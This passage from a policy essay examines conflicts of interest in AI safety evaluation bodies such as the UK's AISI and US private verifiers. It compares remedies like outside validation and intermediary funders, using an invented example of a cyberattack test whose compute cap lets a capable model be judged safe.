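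| Firewall with outside validation | Blind trials on models with known abilities can expose a bad test before a disaster does | Results soon go out of date; a strict firewall stops scarce experts from sharing what they know | Good if validation is frequent and technical staff can still talk |
| Publication rights | Researchers can publish unwelcome results, and outsiders can check their methods | Some details must stay secret; outsiders can't rerun a test on an unreleased model | Good for methods and scores, weaker for details about weapons |
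| Recusal and disclosure | Declaring interests is quick and cheap | Strict recusal may leave too few reviewers, especially for secret work | Good for disclosure; recusal only for direct conflicts |
| Intermediary funder | Takes company money without giving companies a say | Needs its own experts and access to models; takes time to set up | Good for company money, but slow |
| Full separation | The evaluator has less reason to defend tests it didn't buy | Divides a small group of experts and slows repairs | Poor for now |

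An evaluator probably couldn't fully adopt all six remedies, because they require many of the same people. A research council, a validation team and an intermediary funder would all need reviewers who understand frontier models and have no conflicts of interest.

A separate funder would also need experts, and some would probably come from AISI, which supports the low rating for full separation. This rating is still the easiest to dispute, because one could argue that if experts are scarce, AISI shouldn't use them to run grant competitions. The rating should rise if more people learn to do this work or if companies have to give evaluators access.

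### One test, six remedies

Suppose a state evaluator pays a university team £1 million to build a test of whether an AI model can break into a hospital's computer network. A fifth of the money comes from an invented AI company, Brightwater, through a fund that the evaluator runs. (The Alignment Project has company backers too, but its purpose is to find ways of making models safe.)

The team limits each attempt to £20 of computing, because the models in its pilot study did no better with more. A year later, the evaluator runs the test on Brightwater's new model before release. The model breaks in on 4 of 50 attempts, or 8 per cent. The evaluator's threshold for calling a model dangerous is 20 per cent, so it reports that this model is not dangerous.

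Unlike the older models, this model keeps making progress when it has more computing. With £200 of computing per attempt, it would succeed in 21 of 50 attempts, or 42 per cent. Brightwater's engineers suspect this, but nobody asks them. Repeating the test at the higher limit would cost £10,000, or 1 per cent of the original grant.

#### Selection by another body

A research council would probably have funded the same team. The £20 limit was sensible when the team proposed it, so expert reviewers had no reason to object.

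The council would have helped if the problem had started earlier, for example if Brightwater had used a vote on the fund's projects to favour this test over a more expensive one with no spending limit. Letting the council choose the projects would then have removed Brightwater's influence.

#### A firewall with outside validation

A firewall could make matters worse. The grants officer who read the pilot results knows that the team chose the limit to suit older models, but a strict firewall would stop them from warning the testers. The officer could stay out of decisions about the new model and still be allowed to explain how the test works.

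Outside validation would be more useful. A second team could train five models to break into such networks, some quickly and others only after a long effort, then run the test on those five and five others. If the test missed the slow ones, the team would have good reason to suspect that the spending limit was the cause.

The test might have passed a validation the year before, when no model could make much use of extra computing, so the evaluator would have to repeat the validation as models improved. The validators would also need a model about as capable as Brightwater's, which they might be able to get only from Brightwater or a competitor.

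#### Publication rights

A right to publish would let the university team release its pilot results and explain the £20 limit even if the evaluator or Brightwater objected. A reader might then ask whether the limit still made sense. But outsiders couldn't try the new model until its release, which could be too late for the hospital.

The evaluator could help readers more by publishing results at several spending levels. Suppose the model succeeded once in 50 attempts at £5, twice at £10 and four times at £20. Such small numbers could be due to luck, but they would give the evaluator a good reason to try £40 and £80 before calling the model safe.

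#### Recusal and disclosure

Suppose 40 people are qualified to review this test. If 16 work for AI companies, 9 others take company money and another 8 hold or want grants from the evaluator, strict recusal leaves 7. If 3 of those have no security clearance, only 4 can do the review. They could check one model but might not have time to check every new one.

Readers should know that Brightwater paid a fifth of the cost, but disclosing this would direct their suspicion at the company's money when the error came from an outdated limit. Disclosing how the team chose the limit might be more useful.

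#### An intermediary funder

An intermediary such as the Health Effects Institute could have taken Brightwater's money without giving Brightwater any say over projects. The intermediary's review committee would also have examined the finished test. But no model at that point could use the extra computing, so the committee might have approved the limit too.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a more useful arrangement. Their proposed fund for private evaluations would keep a protected reserve for replication and retesting, which neither the funders nor the original evaluators could block. Drawing on it would require a documented reason, which could be that a model was still improving at the highest spending level tested. That reason would have justified the £10,000 rerun.

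#### Full separation

If a separate agency had commissioned the test, the evaluator might find it easier to admit that the limit was wrong, at least until it had published several reports based on that limit. But its staff would probably know less about how the researchers chose the limit. They might have to ask the other agency to change the test, and if Brightwater had lent them the model for only three weeks, a later answer would be useless.

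Of the six remedies, recent outside validation has the best chance of catching this error before release, and an intermediary's reserve could pay for the rerun. Most of the others deal with who chose or paid for the research, which wasn't the problem here. But both the validation and the rerun need access to a capable enough model, and none of the remedies forces Brightwater to provide one.

### Proposals for AISI's status

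In 2024 the UK government was drafting an AI bill that, according to press reports, would have turned AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not direct day to day. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) supported this change but opposed making AISI a regulator. It argued that regulatory powers would damage AISI's standing as a trusted technical body and its working relationship with companies. It also warned that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had never received its planned independence and had been less effective as a result.

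That change, which hasn't happened, would give AISI some protection from ministers but would not fix its self-review problem. In fact, the Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to keep developing test methods and to expand its research grants. It also saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to safety testing, which would make rules about donors more important. Its proposal that AISI publish how much money it receives and how it spends it would help outsiders check for both problems.

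ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, wants AISI to become a regulator. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* (2025) proposes requiring developers to get a licence to train any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Large data centres and developers who build on a licensed model would also need licences. A new AI Security Board could order a model's shutdown.

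Under this plan, AISI would no longer rely on companies' goodwill for access. It would also face more challenges to its methods from companies that lost a licence, though errors that make models look safe would still be harder to find. Because AISI could stop a company from operating, its mistakes would do more damage, whether they made a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

ControlAI calls its proposed regulator independent but would have put it under the technology department, which also wanted AI investment. This is close to the arrangement that failed at the US Atomic Energy Commission. A new Scientific Advisory Group would supply expertise, but the proposal has no rule about members' grants or ties to companies.

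#### Keeping AISI out of research funding

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, although it has already funded dozens of projects. Their concern is staff time. AISI's technical staff are its most important asset, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should use them where it can add something that others can't.

One proposal is for AISI to work with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious, high-risk research, on topics such as tracing what AI agents do. AISI would help set the research priorities and lend ARIA its technical teams. This would reduce the risk that, once funding is separated from evaluation, the new funder ignores what the evaluator needs. But staff who helped ARIA design a test might later use it at AISI and would then be judging their own work.

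Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, says ARIA has its own independence problem. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), states that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked the AI minister whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

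The letter doesn't show that Clifford influenced a grant. Still, recusal would be difficult for anyone in that position, because Anthropic could have an interest in much of the AI research ARIA might fund. A chair also influences the agency's general direction. Moving AISI's research money to ARIA could reduce one conflict of interest but make another worse. Before choosing a new funder, the government should check who runs it and where they are likely to work next.

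#### Parliament's proposals

*Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. Among other things, Britain lacks statutory powers to get access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to halt a model's deployment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also says that the government must decide which risks are acceptable and be accountable to Parliament for those decisions. This would separate the scientific assessment of a model from the political decision about it.

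None of the ten gaps concerns an evaluator that judges its own tests. Even so, a legal right to access models would help the remedies more than any single change to AISI's grant rules, because a validation team can't work without that access. The right would be hard to enforce, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make access a condition of offering a model in Britain, but a company might then delay releasing its models there.

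Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has called for a new oversight body with power over the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). If Parliament created it, AISI could concentrate on testing while the new body made binding decisions, similar to the division between EFSA and the European Commission.

The government hasn't committed to any of these plans. In a September letter, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

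Some of the plans could be combined. Parliament could give a regulator the power to demand models, make AISI an arm's-length body that tests them, and let AISI keep enough research money to fix its tests. It could also require AISI to pay for outside validation without choosing the validators. AISI would then keep its expertise, and companies would find it harder to stop cooperating after an unwelcome finding.

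### The move to Resolution

Several of AISI's leading alignment researchers have already taken their work elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, co-founded a non-profit called Resolution with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from its alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models learn, and more AISI researchers joined later. On its podcast, 80,000 Hours introduced Irving as Resolution's chief scientist. (The interviewer had tested unreleased models at AISI, another sign of how small the field is.)

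The new organisation has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's fund and nearly twice AISI's annual budget. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

The move doesn't show that combining research with evaluation had compromised the researchers' work at AISI. Resolution explains its wish to be independent by comparing itself with AI companies rather than with government. Its founders think that if they find alignment is very difficult, it will be easier to say so from outside a company. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches.

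The move also did not solve AISI's self-review problem. Resolution will look for ways to make superintelligent AI safe, including mathematical arguments that a training method will work, but AISI still tests models with methods it developed or paid for. Some of the people who could have criticised those methods from inside AISI have left.

Resolution's researchers might become useful outside critics because they know how AISI works and Resolution doesn't depend on AISI for its grant. But they are former colleagues of the people they would be reviewing, and some helped run AISI's research programme. AISI could ask them for written criticism and have someone else decide whether it was right.

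Resolution depends on others too. Coefficient Giving is its only funder at first, though Resolution hopes to add more later. It will also need models from AI companies, which it expects may refuse to share their best ones unless it invests heavily in security. Researchers who leave government can escape its rules and low salaries, but they may still need the goodwill of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The move also shows that governments can't retain experts just by assigning their work to a particular agency. If Parliament transferred AISI's research budget to another agency, the researchers might leave for a non-profit or a company. Any plan for separation should include an estimate of how many would stay in government.

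### Private verification bodies

Several American states want private organisations to assess whether AI systems meet set safety criteria. Kalkar and colleagues call these independent verification organisations. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets them apply for official recognition, but it doesn't require AI companies to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require large frontier developers to be assessed every six months.

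Private organisations could add staff and methods that state evaluators lack. They would also be less exposed to pressure from a minister who wants good news about an AI investment. But Kalkar and colleagues observe that, for now, companies mostly decide whether to invite an evaluator, and often choose and pay for the evaluation. An evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take risky securities to another agency if the first one refused a top rating.

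Better access won't necessarily solve the independence problem. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but disagreements soon arose over publishing the findings. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also influence the timing and scope of outside assessments. They recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and a non-profit body to audit the auditors.

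#### Who should pay them

Hassabis's proposed testing body is modelled on FINRA, an organisation that the American brokerage industry pays to regulate it. The Council on Foreign Relations piece warns that such a body could have the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies. FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry ones, but critics worry that the public representatives' interests can change.

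The proposal published by the Council on Foreign Relations would divide the work and the money into three parts. Only neutral funders would pay for the standards that define a safe model, while industry money would go towards shared testing tools. Evaluation would be a separate function with its own funding.

This is a sensible rule, but standards and tools can be hard to tell apart. In the hospital example, the £20 limit was a setting in the test software. Brightwater could have paid for that software as a shared tool, even though the limit determined whether Brightwater's model counted as dangerous. So neutral funders would have to control any setting that could change a verdict.

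Kalkar and colleagues propose a stronger separation between companies and evaluators. The law would require companies to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator for each job. Evaluators couldn't sell advice to the companies they assessed. All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in a larger role for outside evaluators. Their rules would still make it much harder for a company to shop around for a lenient evaluator.

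#### The state's role

State evaluators could acquire new conflicts of interest if they had to supervise private evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a federal discussion draft from June 2026 that would have CAISI license private evaluators. Under the July bill, the Commerce Department would issue the licences instead, and CAISI would develop standards and evaluation frameworks. If CAISI did both jobs, a private evaluator that found a serious fault in a CAISI test would have to criticise the agency that controlled its licence.

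Kalkar and colleagues think that whoever licenses evaluators shouldn't also conduct evaluations. That would rule out CAISI as the licensing body unless it gave up testing, which would waste much of its expertise. Another part of the Commerce Department could issue the licences, although it would answer to the same secretary as CAISI.

State and private evaluators could also check each other's tests. AISI has reasons to defend its own methods and to avoid embarrassing ministers, while a private evaluator may want to please AI companies. These interests won't always coincide, so each could catch some errors that the other would rather ignore. They would need different tests as well as different staff, because if both ran the hospital test with a £20 limit, both would call Brightwater's model safe.
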